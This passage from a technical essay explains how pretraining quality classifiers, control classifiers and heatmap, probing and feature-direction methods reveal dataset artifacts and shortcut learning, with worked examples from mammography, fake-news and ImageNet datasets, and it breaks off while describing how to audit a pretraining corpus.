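But the benefit depends on the test. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3 but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. When the researchers searched for the best training mix for each test, the mix for MMLU had much more science and academic writing, while the one for HellaSwag had more tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies. A filter that improves the score on one test can therefore remove text that would help with the other.

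They also measured how much of each classifier's benefit came from the topics and formats it favoured. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. They then chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format, matching the proportions each classifier had selected.

| Classifier | Score with the classifier | Score with only its mix of topics and formats | Share of the gain recovered |
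|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 52.8 | 35% |

In these tests, FineWeb-Edu's classifier worked mainly by changing the mix of pages, while DCLM's worked more through which pages it selected within each combination. DCLM's classifier may have selected for better writing or more accurate information, but it may also have used finer details of layout and style that the 24 formats don't capture.

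Nait Saada and colleagues define quality without relying on a benchmark. Under their definition, a model trained on the cleaner of two sets of documents should predict even the messier set better than a model trained on the messier set does. This mostly held when they created messy data by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold consistently when they used a quality classifier to separate good documents from bad. They therefore see the classifier mainly as a way to improve benchmark results. But a filter could select excellent science articles and still fail this demanding test because those articles teach a model little about recipes or football reports.

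The newest evidence suggests that human judgement and training results can agree. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection in November, tested classifiers on a small set of web pages that Reflection's researchers had chosen as clearly good or bad. Some were deliberately difficult, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier had an AUC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, barely better than guessing. Reflection's classifier, trained on a strong language model's judgements, reached 0.91.

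Reflection's researchers then trained models on the same English web text, using each classifier to decide which documents to repeat more often. Models trained with DCLM's classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computing power to predict general web text as well as those trained with Reflection's. So the classifier that agreed best with people's judgements also gave the best training results, although the report cautions that such agreement doesn't always predict training results. The comparison used the company's own test pages and measured how well models predicted text, not how well they answered questions. FineWeb-Edu's low AUC is unsurprising, because a good page need not be useful for teaching children.

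Reflection oversampled rare page formats when choosing documents for its language model to label. This may make it harder for the classifier to treat a common format as a sign of quality, but Reflection doesn't report testing whether layout alone still changes a score.

Some developers now apply quality scores separately within each topic. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an open language model whose developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of documents in each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times. This prevents high-scoring topics from displacing others, but a high-scoring layout can still become more common within every topic. Repetition can strengthen that effect, so an audit that compares kept and dropped documents should also count how often each kept document appears in training.

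## Testing a labelled dataset before training a model

Before training a model, developers can test a dataset for label-correlated artifacts with a control classifier, a simple classifier that receives only information that should not reveal the label, such as the width and height of each image. If that information is unrelated to the label, the classifier's AUC will be about 0.5. A much higher AUC means that a model may be able to do well on the dataset without learning the intended task.

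### Running the controls

In their November 2026 audit of six public mammography datasets, Toufah and colleagues used a procedure that would work for most labelled image collections:

1. List the features that should not predict the label. For images, these include file dimensions, overall texture, the name of the batch or hospital, and a record's position in the list.
2. Choose a score that will halt the project, and write it down before running anything. The audit used an AUC of 0.60.
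3. Put all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier can't score well by recognising patients.
4. Train a separate classifier on each feature or small group of features, using default settings. Toufah and colleagues used boosted decision trees and left them untuned, so that nobody could say they had adjusted the test until a dataset failed.
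5. If a control reaches the threshold, find out why before training the main model.

Splitting by source instead of by patient shows whether an association carries over to a new source. This split doesn't work for the batch-name control, because a classifier can't learn anything about a name that appears only in the test data. For texture, both splits are worth trying. A high score under the patient split that disappears under the source split suggests that texture predicted the label only by revealing the source.

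The controls take little computation. The dimensions are in each file's header, so the software doesn't have to open the image itself. Reading 10,229 headers took about four minutes. The texture control is slower because it scales every image to the same size and calculates four measures of sharpness, edge strength and contrast.

The table shows the main results, with a dash where the researchers reported no score.

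| Dataset | Dimensions | Texture | Batch name | Record order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | 1.000 | 0.863 | – | – |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | 0.979 | 0.847 | – | – |
| CMMD, both parts | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.775 | – |
| CMMD, first part only | 0.500 | 0.581 | – | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.654 | – | – | 0.540 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | 0.573 | – | – | – |
| INbreast | 0.486 | – | – | – |
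| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | – | 0.507 | – | – |

### Image size in KAU-BCMD

KAU-BCMD is a collection of mammograms from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, labelled with the BI-RADS categories radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means the radiologists saw nothing of concern, while 4 and 5 mean they suspected cancer. Toufah and colleagues compared category 1 with categories 4 and 5 in two copies of the dataset, one they already had and one from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

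| Category | Images | Sizes in the local copy (pixels) | Sizes in the public archive (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,865 | 2816 × 3584, 1284 × 577, 824 × 578 | The same three |
| 4 | 102 | 467 × 578, 482 × 578 | 1267 × 578, 1282 × 578 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 different sizes | 24 different sizes |

In both copies, no suspicious image has the same dimensions as a normal one. Both groups contain whole breasts rather than close-ups of lesions, so the difference doesn't come from what the images show. Separate export or cropping procedures would explain it, although the researchers don't know how the files were made.

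The AUC for the public archive is 0.979 instead of 1 because of one patient, who has all four of the images that are 1,282 pixels wide. When that patient is in the test data, the training data has no images of this width. The width falls between 1,267 (suspicious) and 1,284 (normal), and the classifier groups it with the normal images. Those four images are 3.2% of the 126 suspicious images, so even ranking them last would leave an AUC of 0.968. A lookup of exact sizes would classify every image correctly.

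Most image networks need inputs of one size, so a developer might expect resizing to solve the problem. Toufah and colleagues tried three remedies, and none of them worked:

| Remedy | Control | AUC, local copy | AUC, public archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize every image to 224 × 224 | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Scale the short side to 467 pixels, then resize to 224 × 224 | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
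| Keep only images below 0.5 megapixels | Dimensions and texture | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Resizing makes the dimensions equal but affects the two groups differently. In the local copy, each pixel of a 224 × 224 image stands for about 200 original pixels in the largest normal images, but only about five in a typical category 4 image. The researchers think resizing can't give the two groups the same processing history, though they didn't test this explanation further. The third remedy failed because even the smaller images didn't match in size. In the local copy, the remaining normal images had 0.48 megapixels and most of the suspicious ones had 0.27.

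Researchers have reported very high scores on this dataset. *MammoViT* (Al Mansour, Alshomrani et al., 2025) reported 97.4% accuracy in sorting KAU-BCMD images from Kaggle, resized to 224 × 224, into four categories. *Multi-Scale Vision Transformer with Optimized Feature Fusion for Mammographic Breast Cancer Classification* (Ahmed, Elazab et al., 2025) reported 98.2% accuracy and an AUC of 0.989.

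The audit didn't examine either model, so we don't know whether they relied on traces of image size. Both also had to recognise category 3, which the audit left out. Al Mansour and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer categories before splitting the data again into training and test sets, which can inflate a score by putting near-copies of the same case in both. Because texture alone gives an AUC of about 0.85 after resizing, a high score on these images is weak evidence that a model can recognise cancer.

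### Batch and record order in the Chinese database

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) has a different problem. Its patient identifiers begin with D1 or D2, depending on which part of the database they belong to. The second part contains 753 of the 1,316 malignant breasts (57.2%), but only 12 of the 556 benign ones (2.2%). By the formula for a yes-or-no feature, the prefix alone gives:

AUC = (1 + 0.572 − 0.022) / 2 = 0.775

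This imbalance arises because Cai, Wang and colleagues assembled the second part to study the molecular subtypes of breast cancer and so included only patients with cancer, as they explain in *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types* (2023). The few benign entries probably show those patients' other breasts, judging by a note from The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the database.

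The dimensions control couldn't detect this, because all 5,202 images measure 2294 × 1914 pixels. A feature that never varies has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever else is wrong with the data. According to Cai and colleagues, the images came from two hospitals and from machines by two manufacturers, so their identical size doesn't show that they have a common source.

The texture control failed on the pooled data, so Toufah and colleagues examined the two parts separately. They kept only the first part, which passed both the dimensions and texture controls, as their corrected dataset.

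Later they tried one more control, using only the number in each patient's identifier. It predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.9926 on the test data. The reason is clear when the records are divided into ten equal groups in numerical order:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share malignant | 54% | 36% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

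The list contains long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. Splitting by patient doesn't help, because each test patient's neighbours in the list are other patients. Most of them have the same diagnosis as the test patient, and many are in the training data.

A model that receives only pixels has no access to the identifier, so this failure is less serious than the one in KAU-BCMD. It would matter if a developer left the identifier among the model's inputs, or divided the list into consecutive blocks without shuffling it. A test set made from the last tenth of the list, for example, would be almost entirely malignant.

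Record order could also matter if it follows the scan date or the machine used, since either might leave a trace in the image. Toufah and colleagues didn't test this. One test would be to train a classifier on only the malignant images to predict which part of the list each one came from. Since all the images would share a diagnosis, the classifier could only do better than chance by using something else.

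### The threshold and later choices

The 0.60 threshold is a convention for deciding when to investigate, not a boundary between safe and unsafe data. Toufah and colleagues justify it partly by noting that, among the controls that scored near 0.5, the largest standard deviation across repeated splits was 0.022, which puts 0.60 well outside the range of chance.

But an artifact can be harmful even if its AUC is below 0.60. The copyright mark on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures barely reaches that threshold. A mark on 10% of one class and none of the other would have an AUC of 0.55 and would pass, even though every example with the mark belonged to that class. A developer should therefore also check whether any single value of a feature occurs almost entirely with one label.

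Toufah and colleagues recalculated their verdicts with other thresholds. KAU-BCMD and the pooled CMMD failed at every threshold from 0.55 to 0.75. CBIS-DDSM would pass at 0.70, and VinDr-Mammo and the first part of CMMD would fail at 0.55.

The verdict on CBIS-DDSM also depends on which splits are used. The researchers had planned to use a single split but, after seeing the results, decided to average over 20. The averages were 0.688 for calcifications and 0.635 for masses, both above the threshold, but the scores on the official splits were 0.563 and 0.588. The official score for calcifications is weak evidence because the researchers had only 37 of the 284 test images.

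Image size in CBIS-DDSM may not be an artifact, because the images are scanned films cropped to the breast and their dimensions may partly reflect breast size. A control relies on the assumption that its input has nothing to do with the label. That assumption may also fail for the texture control, since overall texture may vary with breast density.

The researchers also added the batch-name and record-order controls later. They disclose these choices, but their original plan was an internal document rather than a public registration. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent on this kind of check. Their main findings are easy to verify, because anyone with the files can count the image sizes in KAU-BCMD or the diagnoses in CMMD.

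The audit also doesn't show how much a failed control matters in practice, because Toufah and colleagues didn't train an ordinary classifier with and without the artifacts to measure the effect on its score.

### Controls for text and exam questions

The same approach works for text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) tested a popular dataset for detecting fake news, which has 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that received only each article's "subject" field reached a perfect F1 score of 1.000, because the real articles use two subject labels between them and the fake ones use six others.

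The agency's name was almost as revealing, appearing in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. About 19% of the test articles also had exact copies in the training data. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Even without the 1,000 most influential words, it was 0.926.

Removing the obvious artifact left the underlying difference in place, as with resizing in KAU-BCMD. All the real articles came from one agency, so its writing style still distinguished them. Verma tested models trained on this dataset against LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, and their AUCs were only 0.54 to 0.57. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which probably explains some of the drop, but there is little sign that the models had learned to judge whether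 something is true.

A control for exam questions can hide everything except the answer options. Wang and colleagues ran this control on their medical image questions. On one of the six collections, a classifier given the options, features derived from them and the collection's name chose the right answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

One clue was that the correct answer in 306 questions was noticeably longer or more specific than the other options. After the researchers edited the options to remove this difference, the accuracy of models that received the complete questions fell by 6.6 percentage points.

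### What a pass proves

Passing a control shows only that one classifier found nothing in one set of features. Toufah and colleagues stress that a pass does not certify a dataset. INbreast and VinDr-Mammo each passed a single control, and the first part of CMMD passed two before failing another.

A control that tests one feature at a time cannot detect some artifacts. Suppose every image has a red or blue stamp in each of two corners, and is labelled positive if the stamps match and negative if they differ. If red and blue are equally common in each corner, either stamp alone has an AUC of 0.5, but the two together determine every label.

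In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets that show this effect, then found it in SNLI, a real collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had considered a pair "hard" if a model that saw only the second sentence got it wrong. By adding trivial patterns from the first sentence, Feng and colleagues solved 15% of these hard pairs. Running one more control with all the suspect features together therefore makes sense.

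Controls also can't show whether a model uses the evidence it receives. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) tested this by swapping evidence between items in benchmarks that provide it with each item. In a synthetic version of the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, metadata predicted the outputs only moderately well, but swapping the evidence didn't change them, which a check of the metadata alone could have missed.

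### Ranking metadata by usefulness and visibility

A control classifier measures how well a feature predicts the label, but a model can use that feature only if it can detect it in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed a tool called G-AUDIT that measures both. It gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores:

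- Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. In CMMD, for example, the uncertainty about whether a breast is malignant is 0.88 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing which part the breast belongs to reduces it to 0.64 bits. G-AUDIT then adjusts this reduction so that attributes with different numbers of categories are comparable.
- Detectability is how well a neural network can predict the attribute from the image. The network is trained on some of the images and tested on the rest, in rotation, until every image has a prediction.

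An attribute that correlates with the diagnosis can seem more detectable in the images than it is. In *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) gave skin images an invented attribute that was more common among malignant lesions, without changing the images. Networks still predicted the attribute much better than chance, because they could recognise malignancy and guess the attribute from that. Once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis, the attribute no longer seemed detectable. When a disease affects how an image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images.

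Pavlak and colleagues also tested the method with artifacts they had added themselves. It detected 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength. The four it missed all involved light JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the models' accuracy.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, to see which attributes might help a model tell malignant lesions from benign ones:

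| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes probably reflect the camera or clinic. The networks could detect the original height and width even after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, which is consistent with the failed remedies in KAU-BCMD. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three most worrying attributes.

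These scores can rank attributes within a dataset but aren't comparable across datasets, so G-AUDIT has no equivalent of the 0.60 threshold. To show what a utility score could mean in practice, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it correlated with the label. They then tested the trained models on images where the relationship was reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the top ISIC attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real artifacts are usually harder to see and their relationship with the label rarely reverses completely.

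G-AUDIT can also assess tables of patient data. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. A missing value may reflect what staff chose to measure rather than the patient's condition.

The two approaches work well together. Control classifiers are quick enough to run on every new dataset. G-AUDIT requires training networks for each attribute, but it can show whether a feature flagged by a control classifier is visible in the images. For instance, G-AUDIT could answer the open question about record order in CMMD.

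Neither can test an attribute that nobody has recorded or calculated. The dataset paper *King Abdulaziz University Breast Cancer Mammogram Dataset (KAU-BCMD)* lists the scan date, patient number, age, breast, view, BI-RADS category and file path for each record. An auditor who used only that list would have missed image size, which revealed the label.

### Why age doesn't stop a study

In CMMD, age alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.683, well above the threshold, but Toufah and colleagues exempt it because its link with cancer can be real. Rejecting every dataset with this association would exclude accurate samples of real patients.

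Age had an AUC of 0.674 within the first part of CMMD alone, so most of its association with cancer doesn't come from pooling the two parts. Pooling could still have exaggerated the association, because patients in the second part, all of whom have cancer, are almost four years older on average than those in the first.

G-AUDIT can't be used to determine whether a model should use an attribute. In ISIC 2019, age had a fairly high utility but ranked as a smaller risk because it was hard to detect in the images. If it had been easy to detect, someone with medical knowledge would still have had to make that judgement. Pavlak and colleagues made it in advance for another skin dataset, leaving age, sex and body location out of their ranking of concerns because all three are clinically relevant.

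The score for age is still worth reporting because the main model should beat it. A cancer detector with an AUC of 0.68 on CMMD does no better than a rule that uses only the patient's age.

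## Finding artifacts with a trained model

Developers can also train an ordinary model and examine what it relies on to find artifacts that nobody thought to test for with a control classifier.

### Heatmaps and how to cluster them

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright mark on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures with a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before it. LRP starts with the network's score for a category, such as "horse", and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron's share of the score, its relevance, goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

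R_i = sum over all j of (z_ij / total contributions to j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original score. If the score for "horse" is 8 and the pixel scores in the copyright mark add up to 6, LRP attributes three-quarters of the score to the mark.

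Somebody still has to look at the heatmaps, which is slow for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for sets of items that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.
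4. Check how clearly the groups separate. The algorithm produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two of them indicates distinct groups.
5. Look at a few examples from each group.

For the classifier that relied on the copyright mark, this produced four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the last two groups they highlighted the mark, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other.

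Clustering also showed that the deep network used border padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. A highlighted strip of blue at the edge of a single picture looks like part of the sky, but the pattern is clear when the strip recurs across a whole group of heatmaps. The researchers knew to look at aeroplanes because the eigenvalues for that category had a large jump.

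The method needs access to the model's internal calculations and enough affected images to form a group. It compares heatmaps by position, so it will probably work less well on a logo whose position varies. An ordinary heatmap can't locate traces that cover the whole image, such as those left by compression.

### Testing heatmaps on planted artifacts

Researchers can measure how well heatmaps find artifacts by planting one. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) added a small white square to the top-left corner of every automobile picture in a training set of cars and cats. The trained model was right 98% of the time on test images with the square and 63% of the time on those without it. On the marked images, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the square 96% of the time with a saliency map and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM, both common methods.

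These detection rates are excellent, but they don't show whether a heatmap would also highlight a mark the model had not learned to use. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers trained one set of models with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermarks.

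| Training images | AUC, watermark mostly on dogs | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Only the first set of models had learned the watermark as a shortcut. But all five heatmap methods, including LRP with the settings used on the horse pictures, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for every set of models. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

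The heatmaps weren't entirely wrong, because the watermark slightly affected even the models trained without it. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had the watermark. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a category, which may have hidden some differences between the models. Still, a highlighted watermark clearly isn't enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut. This doesn't undermine the horse result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the effect of cutting out the mark and pasting it in.

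Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had found a similar problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest children so that a model for estimating bone age would learn to rely on it. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for tagged images from models that did and did not rely on the tag, along with results from a similar experiment on dog breeds.

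| Heatmap method | Bone age, model relies on tag | Bone age, model does not | Dog breeds, model relies on tag | Dog breeds, model does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, the gradient method highlighted the tag slightly more closely when the model did not use it than when it did. None of the methods reliably detected a third kind of model, which relied on a blurred background.

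The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answer for a classifier that relied on an artifact was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible artifacts, the median fell to 2 with the method that measures the effect of a concept the user names in advance, and stayed at 3 with the other two.

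Other work is somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect artifacts nobody knows about. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network and tested whether tools helped people find them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) cites a 49% success rate on that benchmark for crowdworkers, who chose among eight options and would have scored 12.5% by guessing. But having a list of options made the task easier than noticing an artifact without one.

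Comparing many heatmaps across several models may also help find artifacts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes models trained to tell horses from zebras on datasets with different shares of watermarked images. When about 25% of the images had the watermark, it ranked between second and third on average among 12 parts of the image but changed accuracy by only 3.6%, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

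### Changing the suspected feature

The most direct way to confirm that a model relies on a suspected feature is to add or remove it and measure how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this to check that their models relied on the planted artifacts. They took images without the artifact that the model had not assigned to the artifact's class, added the artifact, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They treated a model as relying on the artifact if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

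The same approach works for text. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested a model that sorted notes on chest X-rays into those with and without a medical finding. Adding the words "chest examination" to every note, which doesn't change its meaning, made the model correctly identify 2.2% fewer of the notes with a finding. The drop is small but consistent with the model having learned that notes on healthy patients often mention the examination itself.

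An edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, for example by covering part of the object. A good test includes a control edit of similar size. Lin and colleagues, for example, erased areas of LAION images in the shape of text from other images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies this rule to heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images. A heatmap must beat the best trivial control under more than one kind of edit, with a margin of error. No method passed this test on one detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited frames as real, but most of them passed on another. A heatmap method therefore needs to be checked again on each new model.

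Most image networks need a complete rectangle of pixels, so researchers who mask part of an image have to fill the gap with something, and the network may respond to the filling. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 that classified a partly masked corgi as a doormat.

Vision transformers avoid this because they divide an image into patches and can process any number of them. Kang and colleagues used a model that divides each image into 196 patches. They ran it on the full image, then again with each patch removed in turn, and recorded how much its confidence in the correct category dropped. They then divided the largest drop from removing a patch outside the object by the largest drop from removing a patch on it. For example, if the largest drop outside the object is 0.12, from a patch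 of watermark, and the largest drop on the object is 0.04, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object.

On ImageNet, some watermarked pictures had high ratios. But among correctly classified pictures, the categories with the highest average ratios included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", where the object is tiny and a keyboard or a player is useful evidence. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing which images to inspect, but it doesn't measure how many contain artifacts.

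The method needs a box around the object in every image. It can also miss a watermark that covers several patches, because the model may still recognise the mark after losing one patch. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against images with known artifacts.

### Searching for directions in feature space

When a feature is hard to add or remove convincingly, developers can look for real pictures that show the feature without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

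Just before its output, their network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, which it multiplies by a category's weights and adds up to get the score for that category. For each category, the researchers took these weighted numbers for all its training images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the images varied most. The score is a sum, so they could split it up by direction:

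score = constant + contribution of direction 1 + contribution of direction 2 + ...

For "hummingbird", one direction corresponded to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the training images.

The researchers kept the 128 directions with the most variation in each category. For each direction, they started with a plain grey image and altered it to increase that direction's contribution. They then selected the ten directions whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the category. For each of these, a person looked at the altered image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and their heatmaps, and marked the direction if all of them mainly showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours overall. A second person checked the marked directions, leaving 322 across 230 categories.

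To confirm their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched Open Images, and in some cases Flickr. They found pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, and eucalyptus without koalas that four different networks all misclassified. This is better evidence than a heatmap because the pictures are real and unedited.

They then chose 100 of the features, collected 75 such pictures for each, and measured how well networks ranked real examples of the category above them. In their main comparison, the average AUC of networks trained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet ranged from 0.630 to 0.882. Networks also trained on larger collections reached up to 0.921. These scores probably exaggerate how often the features cause mistakes, because the researchers included a picture only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it.

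Many of these features reflect real associations, such as koalas living among eucalyptus trees. The US flag in pictures of flagpoles is closer to an artifact, since it probably reflects which countries' photographs the search engines returned. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that a model relies on but that rarely appear with the object in three combined datasets. This search, which also found features for "freight car" and "hummingbird", might help separate artifacts from real associations.

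Neuhaus and colleagues' method needs a network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because the altered images from an ordinary network would look like noise. The method searches for differences within a category, so it misses an artifact that is equally strong in every image, as happens when one source supplies the whole category. Such an artifact becomes part of the constant and produces no direction.

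A direction may also represent something the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to detect a named concept in a model's internal output. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on a skin cancer model after adding a microscope-lens effect to some of the melanoma test images. The effect was absent from the model's training data, but the probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it as its correlation with melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

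Their own method gave it less than 1%, because it measures what each concept explains after accounting for the diagnosis and the other concepts. For models trained on images with the effect, the figure rose to as much as 43%. The method still needs a list of concepts, but it also reports how much of the model's internal variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder can mean the list is missing a shortcut, though it doesn't reveal which one.

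### Models trained without task labels

A foundation model may not produce a category score to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explained the similarity score that a model gives a pair of images. Their method passes this score back through the model, much as LRP does, to find which parts of the two images jointly produced it.

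They tested this on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, by simulating the early COVID-19 pandemic, when cases were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the NIH, all taken before the disease existed, with 535 from a GitHub collection that included patients with and without COVID-19. They trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's output to detect the disease.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. It classified every NIH image correctly, and so many of the negative images came from the NIH that the overall score hid its weaker performance on the GitHub images.

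According to the explanations, much of the similarity within two example pairs of COVID-19 images came from text printed on both images. Such text probably caused the false alarms, since other images on GitHub may have similar text whatever the diagnosis. The researchers could have spotted this without knowing any image's source. But heatmaps tend to highlight sharp edges, which text has. Erasing the text and checking whether the false alarms fell would have been stronger evidence.

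The original CLIP relied on a logo when it compared pictures of garbage trucks. A classifier based on CLIP identified eight types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when researchers added a logo to every picture. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method is more to blame than the data. Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set, because different networks trained on ImageNet make the same mistakes. The two views are compatible. CLIP's training method rewards reading text in images, but only if the captions repeat that text. CLIP was also trained on different data from the other two models, so comparing the three can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

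Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to detect artifacts that have no particular location in an image. They examined a model that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how much an image of a product differs from images of sound ones. Before applying LRP, they converted each image into frequencies, which separate broad shapes from fine detail, and then back into pixels. This doesn't change the model's output, but it lets LRP assign relevance to each frequency.

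The model relied partly on very fine detail in the background. To check whether this mattered, the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out such detail and generally gives better images. The model then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

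## Auditing a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus has no labels for a control classifier to predict, and it is far too large to read. The Slovak part of one multilingual corpus has 26.5 million documents. Someone reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 150 years, and Slovak is a small language on the web. Auditors have to count, search and sample instead:

1. Store each document's web address, its crawl date, the name and version of the parser, and every filter score.
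2. Keep a random sample of the documents that each filter dropped.
3. Count documents and words by site.
4. List the strings and whole texts that occur most often.
5. Read random samples from any group that looks odd, as well as from the whole corpus.
6. Have people who know the language label a sample without knowing where each document came from or why it was chosen.

Developers should do the first two steps while building the corpus, because the information is hard or impossible to recover later. Anyone with a copy of the corpus can do the rest.

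### Keeping records and dropped documents

The web address lets an auditor group documents by source, and the crawl date shows when a pattern appeared. The parser's version matters because parsers leave different amounts of formatting in the text. Filter scores show how close each document came to the cut-off.

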